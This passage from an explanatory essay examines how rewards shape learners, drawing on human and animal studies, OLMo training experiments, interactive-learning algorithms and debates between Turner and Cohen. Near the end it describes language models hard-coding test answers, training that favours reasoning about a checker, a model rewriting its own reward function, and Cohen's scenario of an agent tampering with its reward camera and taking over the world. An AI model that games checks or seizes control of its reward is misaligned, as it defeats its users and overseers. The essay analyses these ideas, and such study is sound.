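| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
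| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers. Clipping can't explain the difference because the update rule in this experiment didn't use it. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn rewards can't explain it either, since that number was the same for both learners.

The same reward can still have a different effect because the update depends on the probability the learner gives each token. A reward, like a penalty, does little to a token that the learner already gives a probability near 1, so it may barely change one checkpoint but change the other substantially. The update also changes weights that the model uses on other problems, which is presumably how coin flips on 500 problems could affect its accuracy on 200 others. Mao and colleagues don't identify which internal property of the checkpoints made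 the difference.

With the earlier checkpoint's answers, a single run that reached 80 per cent accounts for nearly all of the later checkpoint's mean gain. Without that run, the gain falls from 4.5 points to about 0.4. In six of the 16 runs, the later checkpoint ended at 5 per cent or below. Only one of the six statistical comparisons that Mao and colleagues had planned was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. It compared the size of the change, whether up or down. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, this averaged 13.6 points for the later checkpoint and 1.8 for the earlier one. The best-supported conclusion is that the same rewards changed the later checkpoint much more than the earlier one, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

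The method of marking the answers matters as well. The models sometimes answered a question and then invented another, and the main scoring method could pick up a number from the invented one. Mao and colleagues tried a second method that ignored everything after the start of a new question. By that measure, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5 per cent and the later one at 14.5, the reverse of their order under the main method. Training then lowered the earlier checkpoint's average score to 28.8 or 21.2 per cent, depending on whose answers it used, and raised the later one's to 38.4 or 39.3. They hadn't validated this method, but its results make it hard to say that the later checkpoint gained more because it was better at arithmetic. By both methods, though, the two checkpoints responded differently to the same training.

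### The same score before training, a different response to it

Learners that score the same on a test can respond differently to the same training method. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5 per cent of the arithmetic problems, and trained both by the same method, this time rewarding correct answers. The best run reached 8.5 per cent from one checkpoint and 55 per cent from the other. Over four runs each, the average gap was about 26 percentage points, and the same checkpoint scored higher every time. Here each checkpoint wrote its own answers, so the trainer applied the same reward rule to both but the individual rewards differed.

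This makes it harder to predict the effect of a reward from present behaviour. A trainer can use the free-choice baseline to predict that a child will do more sums, because the prediction concerns activities the child already does. A trainer can tell much less from a test score of 3.5 per cent about what a model is close to being able to do, and may have to try some training to find out.

Mao and colleagues gave random rewards to twelve checkpoints from the later phase of OLMo-2's training. The mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. "OLMo doesn't learn from random rewards" is therefore about as unreliable a generalisation as "shock is a reinforcer" was for monkeys, and it should specify at least the checkpoint and the task.

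### Different effects without different readings

The differences between the two checkpoints' existing weights are enough for the same rewards to change them differently, whether or not either model represents anything about being rewarded. Nothing in the experiment supports the claim that the checkpoints understood the rewards differently. As in ordinary training, the rewards never appeared in the text that either model processed, and in half of the comparisons they were given for answers the learner had not produced.

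Another experiment by Mao and colleagues might seem to show that meaning matters. They replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens and trained an OLMo checkpoint with coin flips as rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. When they removed it, every recorded score stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent.

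The instruction, however, describes the task and not the reward. It affects what the model writes, and therefore which habits the coin flips can strengthen or weaken. A model that responds to an instruction in its prompt may still not interpret a score that it never sees. The instruction also didn't reliably improve accuracy, which fell by an average of 3 points over the 32 runs that included it. It mainly made accuracy change more in either direction, by an average of 12.6 points compared with 1.1 without it.

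The Parkinson's patients did see their feedback, and one may have read the word "Incorrect" as useful information while another read it as a rebuke. The experimenters didn't measure this, and their dopamine explanation doesn't depend on it. The study with the two shapes bears more directly on interpretation, because an explanation given after training made neutral shapes count as gains and losses. But all the participants received the same explanation, so the study doesn't show that two people read one signal differently.

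To test whether a learner's interpretation of a signal has an effect, an experimenter would have to keep the learner's needs, skills and update rule the same and change only what the learner had reason to think the signal meant. This is easier with people, because the experimenter can tell them who is sending the signal and why.

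## Reward and punishment as messages between teacher and learner

A pupil who hears "well done" may simply enjoy the praise and try to get more of it, or she may treat it as evidence of what her teacher wants, or of something the teacher knows and she doesn't. The praise then works as a message, and its effect depends on what she infers from it. To predict that effect, a trainer has to know what the learner believes about the person sending the signal.

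*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and punishes her for hoarding them. If she shares only to get praise, she has no reason to share once he stops giving it. If she infers from the praise that sharing leads to something she would want anyway, such as lasting friendships, she has a reason to continue without it. She might also come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. Continued sharing alone is weak evidence that a child has understood a message, though, because habits trained with food also persist for a while after the food stops.

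In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe better evidence from Meyer and others. People who thought a teacher didn't know their ability took praise well and criticism badly. The reverse was true when they thought the teacher did know, perhaps because a teacher who praises an easy success can't expect much of the pupil. These findings concern how people felt and how able they thought they were, not what they did next. Field experiments have measured behaviour, but with less control over what people believed.

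### A fine that doubled lateness

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, the experimenters had six of the centres, chosen at random, post a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. At the time a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres cancelled the fine at the start of week 17 without explaining why. These are the average numbers of late collections per centre per week:

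| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

By Skinner's definition, the fine was not a punisher of lateness, but calling it a reinforcer from the counts of late arrivals alone would be misleading. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill, so parents could read the notice and start coming late before they had paid anything. The announcement may have mattered more than the payments.

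Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. In one, parents learn something about the owner from the fine. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they couldn't rule out that the owner would eventually expel their child. An owner who responds with a 10-shekel fine probably wouldn't go that far. Parents test this over a few weeks, find that nothing worse happens, and come late whenever it suits them. Cancelling the fine doesn't make the owner seem any stricter, so lateness stays high.

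The other explanation is that the fine changed how parents understood the arrangement. Before the fine, they may have seen the teacher who stayed behind as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. Afterwards, they were buying extra child care at 10 shekels a time and saw no reason to feel guilty. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." The explanation from information doesn't need this norm, but they concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation.

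They found some support for the second explanation in another experiment. They paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and also promised some of them 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those promised 0.1 did worst, even compared with those who heard nothing about extra money. A tenth of a shekel is too little to be worth much effort, but mentioning it may have led people to see the test as badly paid work rather than a favour to the experimenters.

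The day-care result has not appeared everywhere. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. It made the fine proportional to the length of the delay and to the parents' income, and in extreme cases it could exclude the child. The possibility of exclusion is the difference from Haifa that matters particularly for the explanation from information, because parents in Haifa could conclude that a small fine was the worst they had to fear, while parents in Asnières could see from the rules that it wasn't. A comparison of one year with the next can't show which feature reduced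 lateness, or whether it would have fallen anyway.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues turned the day-care study into a written scenario and asked people recruited online how late they would expect to be. In their initial results, fines reduced expected lateness, and people's moral and social concerns did not shift as Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. The survey may have missed what mattered in Haifa, because respondents had no real teacher to feel guilty about and could not test the owner's patience over several weeks. But the results are evidence against the idea that merely hearing about a fine turns an obligation into a purchase.

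### A prize the children expected

*Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (Lepper, Greene and Nisbett, 1973) describes a well-known experiment in which a welcome signal reduced a behaviour, whereas the unwelcome signal in Haifa had increased one. The researchers chose 51 nursery-school children, aged about three to five, who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. An experimenter took each child to a separate room to draw for six minutes. Some children had agreed beforehand to draw for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others received the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and the rest neither expected nor received one.

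One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out in the classroom, and observers recorded how much each child used them during free play. The children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.6 per cent of their time drawing. The children who had received nothing spent 16.7 per cent, and those who had received the surprise certificate spent 18.1 per cent.

The surprise group shows that the certificate itself didn't put children off drawing. The groups differed in whether the children had drawn in order to get it. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett thought that a child who draws for a prize may conclude that she draws because of the prize, and so has less reason to draw when there isn't one. This is an inference about herself, although the adult's offer prompts it. But the children who expected a certificate also made more pictures in the six minutes than the others did, and judges rated those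 pictures as worse. Hurried, careless drawing might make drawing less appealing even if the child infers nothing about why she is doing it.

### What an offer gives away

In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2003) built a model in which a reward discourages people because of what it reveals. The person offering the reward knows something the learner doesn't about the task or the learner's ability, so the learner wonders why anyone would think a reward was necessary.

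In a simplified version, a mother wants her son to clear out a shed. He can keep what he finds, which is worth 5 to him, and the work will cost him 2 if the shed is merely untidy or 8 if it is filthy. She has been inside. He can only look through the window, and if the shed is filthy, he notices three times out of four. Having it cleared is worth 10 to her, and she can offer him 4 or nothing.

- **If the shed is untidy,** she offers nothing. He sees nothing wrong and does the job, gaining 5 − 2 = 3.
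- **If the shed is filthy and she offers nothing,** he does the job only in the one case in four where he notices nothing, which is worth 2.5 to her on average.
- **If the shed is filthy and she offers 4,** he gains 5 + 4 − 8 = 1 and does the job, and she is left with 10 − 4 = 6.

So she pays only when the shed is filthy. A son who understands her position can infer this from the offer, even if he hasn't noticed the filth himself. The reward still gets him to clear the shed today, but if she asks him to clear a similar one next month without pay, he expects to lose 3 and refuses. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, rewards can likewise increase effort while they last and reduce it afterwards.

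The example also shows when a learner should draw no such inference from a reward. If a family pays a fixed rate for every chore, a boy can't learn anything about this one from the offer. Once he has spent an afternoon in the shed, he knows what it is like without relying on his mother's offer. The effect should last longer when experience doesn't settle the question, as when a pupil wonders whether she has any talent for mathematics and her father offers her money to pass.

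The model fits the nursery-school experiment only partly. It can explain why the surprise certificate did no harm, since a surprise can't be used to persuade a child to begin. But these children had already chosen to draw with the pens, and it isn't obvious what they could have learned about drawing from an experimenter's offer.

Psychologists have also disagreed about how often rewards do this kind of damage. In *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (1994), Cameron and Pierce combined the results of 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce people's interest in a task. They found a small negative effect on later free-choice behaviour only when people expected a tangible reward, such as money or a prize, simply for doing the task.

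Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They found that tangible rewards reduced how much people later chose to do an interesting task, by 0.40 standard deviations when given for taking part, 0.36 for finishing and 0.28 for doing well. Praise and other positive feedback increased it by 0.33. They also objected that Cameron and Pierce had included dull tasks, in which people had little interest to lose. In 2001, Cameron, Banko and Pierce published a further analysis that separated the two kinds of task. They found that rewards increased later engagement with dull tasks, and reduced it with interesting ones mainly when the rewards were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to how well people did.

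Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides find that praise tends to help interest in an enjoyable task and that an expected prize for merely taking part tends to harm it. They disagree mostly about whether this harm is common enough to worry teachers. Deci and Ryan explain the pattern by how people interpret a reward: they lose interest if it seems meant to control them, and gain interest if it seems to be a sign that they are good at something. Ho and colleagues point out that this roughly matches the difference between a reward as something to collect and a reward as a message.

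### A loop that pays two points a round

A teacher who scores each step as right or wrong can easily mislead a learner that only maximizes its score. Suppose a dog is supposed to walk along a path of three squares, A, B and C, and then into a house. A flowerbed, D, lies beside the path and touches both A and C. The teacher gives +1 for each correct step, including the step into the house. She gives −1 for stepping into the flowerbed and +1 for leaving it and returning to the path at A, since that is the correct step from there.

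The direct route gives +1, +1, +1 and then ends, for a total of 3. But at C the dog can step into the flowerbed instead, return to A and walk up the path again. The loop from A back to A gives +1, +1, −1, +1, or 2 points a round. A dog that goes round ten times before entering the house earns 23. A dog with unlimited time that wants as many points as possible never enters the house.

Discounting later rewards doesn't solve the problem unless the dog is very impatient. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the endless loop from C is worth

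(−1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) / (1 − 0.6561) ≈ 4.2

while entering the house is worth 1. The dog goes home only if γ is below about 0.74. The teacher could instead subtract 3 for stepping into the flowerbed, so that the loop pays nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a general remedy, which is to score each step by how much closer it brings the learner to the goal, so that points gained by advancing are lost by going back. For the same reason, the thirsty animal in Keramati and Gutkin's theory can't profit by drying itself out and drinking again.

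A learner that treats each score as a judgment of the step it has just taken doesn't have this problem, because it never adds the scores up. It concludes that the steps from A to B, B to C and D to A are right and the step from C to D is wrong, so the next time it reaches C, it tries something else.

Ho and colleagues formalise this as an inference about the behaviour the teacher has in mind, which they call the target policy. The learner starts with a probability for each possible target policy, and multiplies it by how likely the teacher would be to give the observed feedback if that policy were the target. Suppose that the dog can go three ways from C, thinks them equally likely to be right, and believes that the teacher gives the wrong verdict one time in ten. After −1 for the flowerbed, the probability that the flowerbed is right falls from 33 per cent to

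0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 5 per cent

and after another −1 it falls below 1 per cent. The size of the score hardly matters here, and a biscuit teaches nothing that a nod wouldn't, provided the dog wants to do what the teacher has in mind.

### How people train a virtual dog

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues used a slightly larger version of this garden to find out which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. Thirty-nine people recruited online watched cartoon dogs take single steps on a grid of nine squares. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

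Someone teaching a reward maximiser should avoid giving feedback that adds up to a positive total over a loop. But the feedback for a six-step loop through the garden added up to +1.20 on average. The 2019 paper reports these results again along with several new experiments. Its analysis also included shorter loops and used each participant's own opinion of what a dog would accept. By that measure, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one loop that they thought a dog would find worthwhile.

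The participants may not have considered a reward-maximising dog at all. Each step involved a different dog, and the experimenters ordered the steps so that none began where the previous one had ended, which would have made a loop hard to notice. The participants also taught in different ways. In the 2019 analysis, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the theory of reward as communication predicts. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Their feedback would let a reward maximiser earn points by walking back and forth, but it would also confuse a learner that took each reward to mean "this action was right". Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" before the rest of the task.

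The result did not depend on whether the signals resembled messages. Ho and colleagues gave 40 new participants a scale of physical signals (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) and another 40 a scale of scolding and praise. In the physical group, 36 people gave feedback that let the learner gain net reward by repeating a loop of actions, as did 35 in the verbal group.

Teachers might stop rewarding loops once a dog has learned. To test this, Ho and colleagues had people train a single dog whose apparent progress was fixed in advance. After two days of perfect behaviour, the dog walked the six-step loop, and 37 teachers gave it an average of +0.67. When 41 other people saw seven perfect days first, the average fell to +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. This second group had gradually reduced their rewards, though they still gave some for correct steps along the path. The evidence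 that teachers reward loops is therefore weaker late in training than at the beginning.

The most direct evidence comes from dogs that did learn from the feedback. In each of three studies, 180 people trained one of six learning algorithms for ten simulated days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward and two inferred the target policy. People in all three studies generally got their learners to stay on the path, but only those training the two that inferred the policy could reliably teach the whole task. The reward maximisers tended to keep moving around to collect praise without entering the house. Learners that were better at maximising reward were usually harder to train.

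The reward maximisers could be taught. A simulated teacher eventually trained all six algorithms by giving large rewards for entering the house by the path and punishing wrong moves. The human teachers had the same buttons but didn't switch to this approach, even when a dog kept circling in front of them. They rewarded intermediate steps no less for the reward maximisers than for the other algorithms. Some may have noticed the problem but couldn't think of a better scheme. Replacing the dog with a cartoon four-year-old called Alex, who had to walk to the bathroom without crossing a white carpet, made little difference.

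The participants were paid small sums to teach cartoon characters online, so the results may not apply to professional dog trainers, who presumably learn not to give rewards for loops. But many of the people who rate machines' behaviour are not professional trainers either. Ho and colleagues also cite studies of revenge in which people who had punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if that person showed that they understood why they had been punished. This suggests that people often want a punishment to be understood as well as to work.

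### Building an interpretation into the machine

In earlier attempts to let ordinary people train machines by reward, the machines often unlearned what they had been taught or picked up habits that their trainers failed to notice, as Ho and colleagues noted in 2017. Several research groups responded to these problems by changing what the learning algorithm assumes about a trainer's feedback.

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which the machine learns to estimate how the trainer would react to each action a in each situation s. It chooses the action with the highest estimate, H(s, a). It doesn't add up the reactions it expects later, because Knox and Stone reasoned that a person who praises a step has already considered where it leads. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER also spreads each piece of feedback over the machine's last few actions. At C in the garden,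 a TAMER dog compares −1 for the flowerbed with +1 for the house and chooses the house.

The same assumption fails with a trainer who uses rewards as incentives. If she gives a biscuit only when the dog enters the house, a TAMER dog learns that entering from C is good but learns nothing about which step to take at A or B. An ordinary reward maximiser can work back from the biscuit to the steps that led to it. Each algorithm does well with the trainer it was designed for and badly with the other.

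TAMER also assumes that an action will keep earning the same feedback. Trainers of the improving dogs in Ho and colleagues' study rewarded the same correct step less and less, and a machine might infer that the step had become less correct. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) designed COACH, an algorithm for trainers who judge an action against what the learner usually does. They found that people gave the same behaviour more favourable feedback if the learner had been improving than if it had been getting worse.

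COACH treats the trainer's feedback as the advantage, the quantity that GRPO calculates by subtracting the group's average score. Suppose that at a fork the left turn leads to 10 points and the right turn to none. A learner that goes left half the time averages 5 points, so the advantage of going left is +5. If it goes left nine times in ten, it averages 9 points and the advantage is only +1. Once it always goes left, the advantage is zero. Under COACH, praise should therefore fade as the learner improves, and when the praise stops, the learner stops learning but keeps what it has learned. If the trainer keeps giving full praise for a habit the learner has mastered, COACH will treat the praise as a sign that the habit is still better than the learner's average.

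Neither algorithm learns much from a trainer's silence, although trainers are often silent. In work published from 2014 onwards, Loftin and colleagues described four kinds of trainer, according to whether they usually reward correct actions and whether they usually punish incorrect ones. Silence from a trainer who rewards correct actions and ignores incorrect ones suggests a mistake, whereas silence from one who punishes incorrect actions and ignores correct ones suggests that the action was correct.

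Their learner turns this into a calculation. It assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with some small probability, say 5 per cent, and that she withholds feedback at different rates depending on whether she thinks the action right or wrong. Suppose she stays silent after 10 per cent of the actions she thinks right and 90 per cent of those she thinks wrong. The chance of silence is then

- after a correct action: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14
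- after an incorrect action: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

so silence makes it about six times as likely as before, in terms of odds, that the action was wrong. With the opposite kind of trainer, the same silence makes it six times as likely that the action was right. If she is equally silent in both cases, silence tells the learner nothing.

One version of the algorithm works without prior information about which kind of trainer it has. It estimates her habits from her responses to actions whose correctness it has already inferred, then uses that estimate to interpret her silence in other cases, though it would still misinterpret her silence if she had stepped away.

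A trainer's silence is neither positive nor negative, and it adds nothing to the total reward. This learner can learn from silence only because it has a model of the trainer. Loftin and colleagues wrote that model themselves, so anyone can look up how the learner will interpret silence. COACH, by contrast, has an assumption about trainers built into its update rule and no model of the person training it. An engineer can therefore get some of the benefits of a learner that interprets feedback without building one that does.

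### The written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

Engineers who write a reward function in advance are also sending the machine a message, and the message may be incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot crossing a landscape. Its designer has only grass and dirt in mind. She writes a reward that favours reaching the target and staying on dirt paths, and tests it on maps with those kinds of ground. The robot is then sent somewhere with lava. The reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight across the lava.

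Their robot asks instead what the designer must have wanted, given that she wrote this reward for those maps. It assumes that she tends to choose a written reward that produces good behaviour by her own standards in the places she was thinking of:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces on the test maps)

where β stands for how reliably she chooses well. The robot then reasons backwards from the written reward to the possible true ones. On the test maps, a true reward that heavily penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour as one that ignored lava or even favoured it, because there was none to cross. The written reward is therefore good evidence about grass and dirt and no evidence at all about lava.

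A robot that is unsure what lava is worth may still cross it. Suppose each step loses the robot 1 point, and a shortcut across three squares of lava saves four steps. If the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, the average is zero, so a robot that maximizes its average score takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot risk-averse, so it gives more weight to the possible loss of 30 points and goes around the lava.

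Such a robot will also avoid harmless things that its designer never thought of, such as a new kind of pavement. It also needs to know which situations she considered. If she had tested the reward on maps with lava and left the penalty out on purpose because the robot was heatproof, the same zero in the same reward function would mean the shortcut was fine.

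## Whether reward is an update, a goal or evidence

The robot that steers around lava treats its written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. Most descriptions of reinforcement learning instead equate the reward with what the designer wanted. They give reward two roles. It changes the learner by entering the update rule, and it is what the learner tries to get. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* gives reward the second role, saying that once the environment sends the agent a reward signal, the agent's goal is "simply to maximise the amount of reward it receives".

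In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) finds it puzzling that reward could be both an update and a goal, at least in people and animals. A signal that changes a learner should be simple enough for a nervous system to produce innately, as it does when the tongue touches sugar. But people may want things for their own sake that no nerve ending responds to, such as the truth about something or a child's happiness.

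In machines, reward can serve as a goal or as an update without serving as both. An engineer can write a program that calculates the expected reward of every plan open to it and carries out the best one. Reward is then the program's goal, but it never changes the program. Another program might learn by reward to turn left at a junction and keep turning left for years after the rewards stop, so that reward changed it without becoming something it pursues. A designer can also make one quantity do both jobs. It is harder to say whether a learner that reward has merely shaped will also come to pursue reward.

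### What a reward strengthens

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained agent generally won't make reward its goal, or in his slogan, that "reward is not the optimization target". He called an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. A reward optimiser trained to eat pizza would skip the pizza if it could get the reward without eating it. The podcast Hear This Idea later put Turner's argument to one of its opponents in the interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

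Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it drops rubbish into a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to the act. Those computations were presumably about rubbish, such as "if there is a can in view, grab it". If none of them involved the button, the update doesn't strengthen any tendency to seek it. Later the robot may become clever enough to work out that the button causes the updates, and consider pressing it. It can foresee that doing so would train it to press the button instead of clearing up rubbish. If it has come to aim at a clean floor, that gives it a reason not to press the button.

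Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which use rewards to adjust the policy directly. He also allowed that someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may have that thought strengthened, and so become a little more interested in reward for its own sake. But he thought such cases needed a special explanation. If the robot learned in a blue room, it would see a blue wall every time it was rewarded, yet few people would expect it to end up pursuing blue walls.

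Ringer points out in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* that in ordinary training the score goes only to the update rule, never to the model. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. Eventually the breeder has dogs that sit on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit.

He uses the comparison to explain an experiment by Langosco and others with the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score throughout training, so the rewards had favoured both equally.

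The breeding comparison is accurate about who handles the score, but a breeder chooses among existing dogs, whereas a training update changes a single network to strengthen what it has just done. Ringer also concludes that a learned goal can't be "get more reward", because the model never sees any. But people can want things they will never see, such as being remembered after they die. A model that has read about how engineers train language models could likewise aim at a score it never sees, by guessing what would earn one.

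### Learners that do pursue reward

Critics replied that Turner's argument covers too few learners. Some systems do choose their outputs by reward. An engineer can have a language model write 50 answers and show the user whichever one a scoring model rates highest. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo searches through possible continuations for moves with a high estimated chance of winning. But its estimates come partly from a network trained on earlier games, so it pursues whatever that network rates highly. If the network had learned to overrate some formation of stones, the program would aim for that formation even when doing so loses the game. So planning over a learned value function doesn't guarantee that the planner pursues the reward.

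A training method that never plans, and only strengthens what has worked, can also produce a learner that tracks reward. For example, one lever might pay out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, with the two occasionally swapping. A network with no memory, trained while the left lever was the good one, will keep pulling left after training ends, whatever happens. Another network has a memory and receives a record of its payouts, and the engineer trains it through many swaps by the same method. A failure on the left lever is four times as likely if the levers have swapped (80 per cent against 20). If the odds of a swap start at 1 to 1,000, five failures in a row bring them to 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. A network that had learned this would move to the right lever after five failures on the left, even with its weights frozen. Ringer's description doesn't fit this network, because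 it receives its payouts as input.

Training can favour the pursuit of reward even when the model doesn't see the score. Suppose a model writes programs, and an automatic checker passes 80 out of 100 when the model simply tries to write correct ones. A model that also reasons about what the checker will accept might get the same 80 passed, plus 10 of the other 20 even though they are wrong. The updates will then favour reasoning about the checker. Developers add to this pressure by comparing the scores that different training methods produce and dropping the methods that do badly. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that training might also favour a single goal that applies in every context because it gets strengthened more often than a goal that applies only in some.

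Turner had partly anticipated this, arguing that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. He also argued that evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making them care much about doing so. Michael Cohen, the guest on Hear This Idea, thinks the analogy with evolution is weak, because evolution is slow and acts only on real lives. Sperm banks haven't existed long enough for evolution to change what people want in response. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could try out a policy in an imagined world with sperm banks and correct it before the situation arose.

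I think both sides should accept that training can separate "get reward" from "do the task" only where an action achieves one without the other, in practice or in the algorithm's simulations. This may happen thousands of times with a poor checker but would never happen with a perfect one.

By 2025, language models were often hard-coding the answers to tests when a user had asked for a working program, and some readers took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. He blamed this reading on the phrase "reward hacking". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had used it for both an agent that tampers with the sensor that computes its reward and an agent that exploits a badly specified reward. Hard-coding is exploitation, and it shows that the model found an unintended way to pass the tests, but not what the model was aiming for. The model may have been trying to pass the tests, rather than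 to write the program the user wanted or to maximize the reward in the update rule.

Turner cited an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead a model in stages to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner also warned against reading too much into model output that gives "to get higher reward" as a reason for doing something. The phrase may loosely mean doing well, or the model may be repeating text about AI from its training data.

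In 2022 Turner assumed that a learner knows nothing about reward when training begins, so thoughts about reward can't be among the first things training strengthens. Language models, however, have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. Turner now thinks a model might come to pursue reward more easily than he had believed, though he still predicts that standard training won't produce one that reliably chooses a higher reward signal over finishing the task. Earlier training on text also mattered in the experiments on OLMo checkpoints, where it determined how much the same rewards changed a model.

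### The box and the camera

Even a learner that uses reward to work out what it should pursue may not be able to tell from the signal alone. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent can never separate the signal from what it is about. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them.

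Cohen explained this on the podcast with an imaginary magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The box removes the usual worry that the trainer has measured the wrong thing. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent then has at least two theories of where reward comes from. The distal theory is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal theory is that it equals the number in the camera's picture.

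| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A better day | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Someone holds a card reading "1" in front of the camera | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The theories fit the data equally well as long as only the first two kinds of day occur, but the distal theory fails once the card is used. After that, an agent that plans for reward will try to control what the camera sees and will no longer care how good the world is. The same ambiguity appears inside the computer. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) points out that an agent could suppose its reward is whatever the operator gives or whatever the machine has stored, and that both fit the past if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

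One of the podcast's hosts suggested showing the camera a few cards during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. The trainer would need some way to tell it, such as a button that cancels the reward. But the proximal theory would still fit the data if it were changed to "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". The agent may find this longer theory less plausible, and Cohen thought it worth finding out whether trainers could make it implausible enough.

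Cohen's full argument ends with the agent taking over the world to protect its camera, and it rests on six assumptions. Two of them are that a takeover is possible and that the agent could defeat people who resisted. They explain why the ambiguity would be dangerous, but the ambiguity arises without them. The others are that the agent

- forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would
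- plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands what information is worth
- doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal theory
- can test the theories cheaply.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box stays at 0.6, the agent gives the proximal theory a probability of 0.1, and making the card would mean losing 0.5 of reward. If the proximal theory is right, the card will earn 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step, so the expected gain from the test is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per remaining step. With five steps left, the total gain is 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 lost, so the agent shouldn't run the test. With a thousand steps left, the gain is 40, and it should. This is why Cohen recommends agents that plan only for the near future.

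The assumption about bias seems to matter most. Cohen himself gives chess as a case where it fails. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler theory than "there is a planet with a computer on it that simulates a chess game and records the result", so a chess program would have no reason to look into the second. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its job needs to add very little to reach the proximal theory. Two learners could therefore interpret the same reward channel differently, one as "win at chess" and the other as "control the reading", depending on which explanations each found plausible before the rewards began.

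Cohen replies to Turner and Ringer that some agents have to learn what they are supposed to do while they are doing it. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, probably the score, as information about its goal, and it can then interfere with that observation. When Turner's side says that a program "just wants to win at chess", Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning. He thinks the two descriptions are equivalent.

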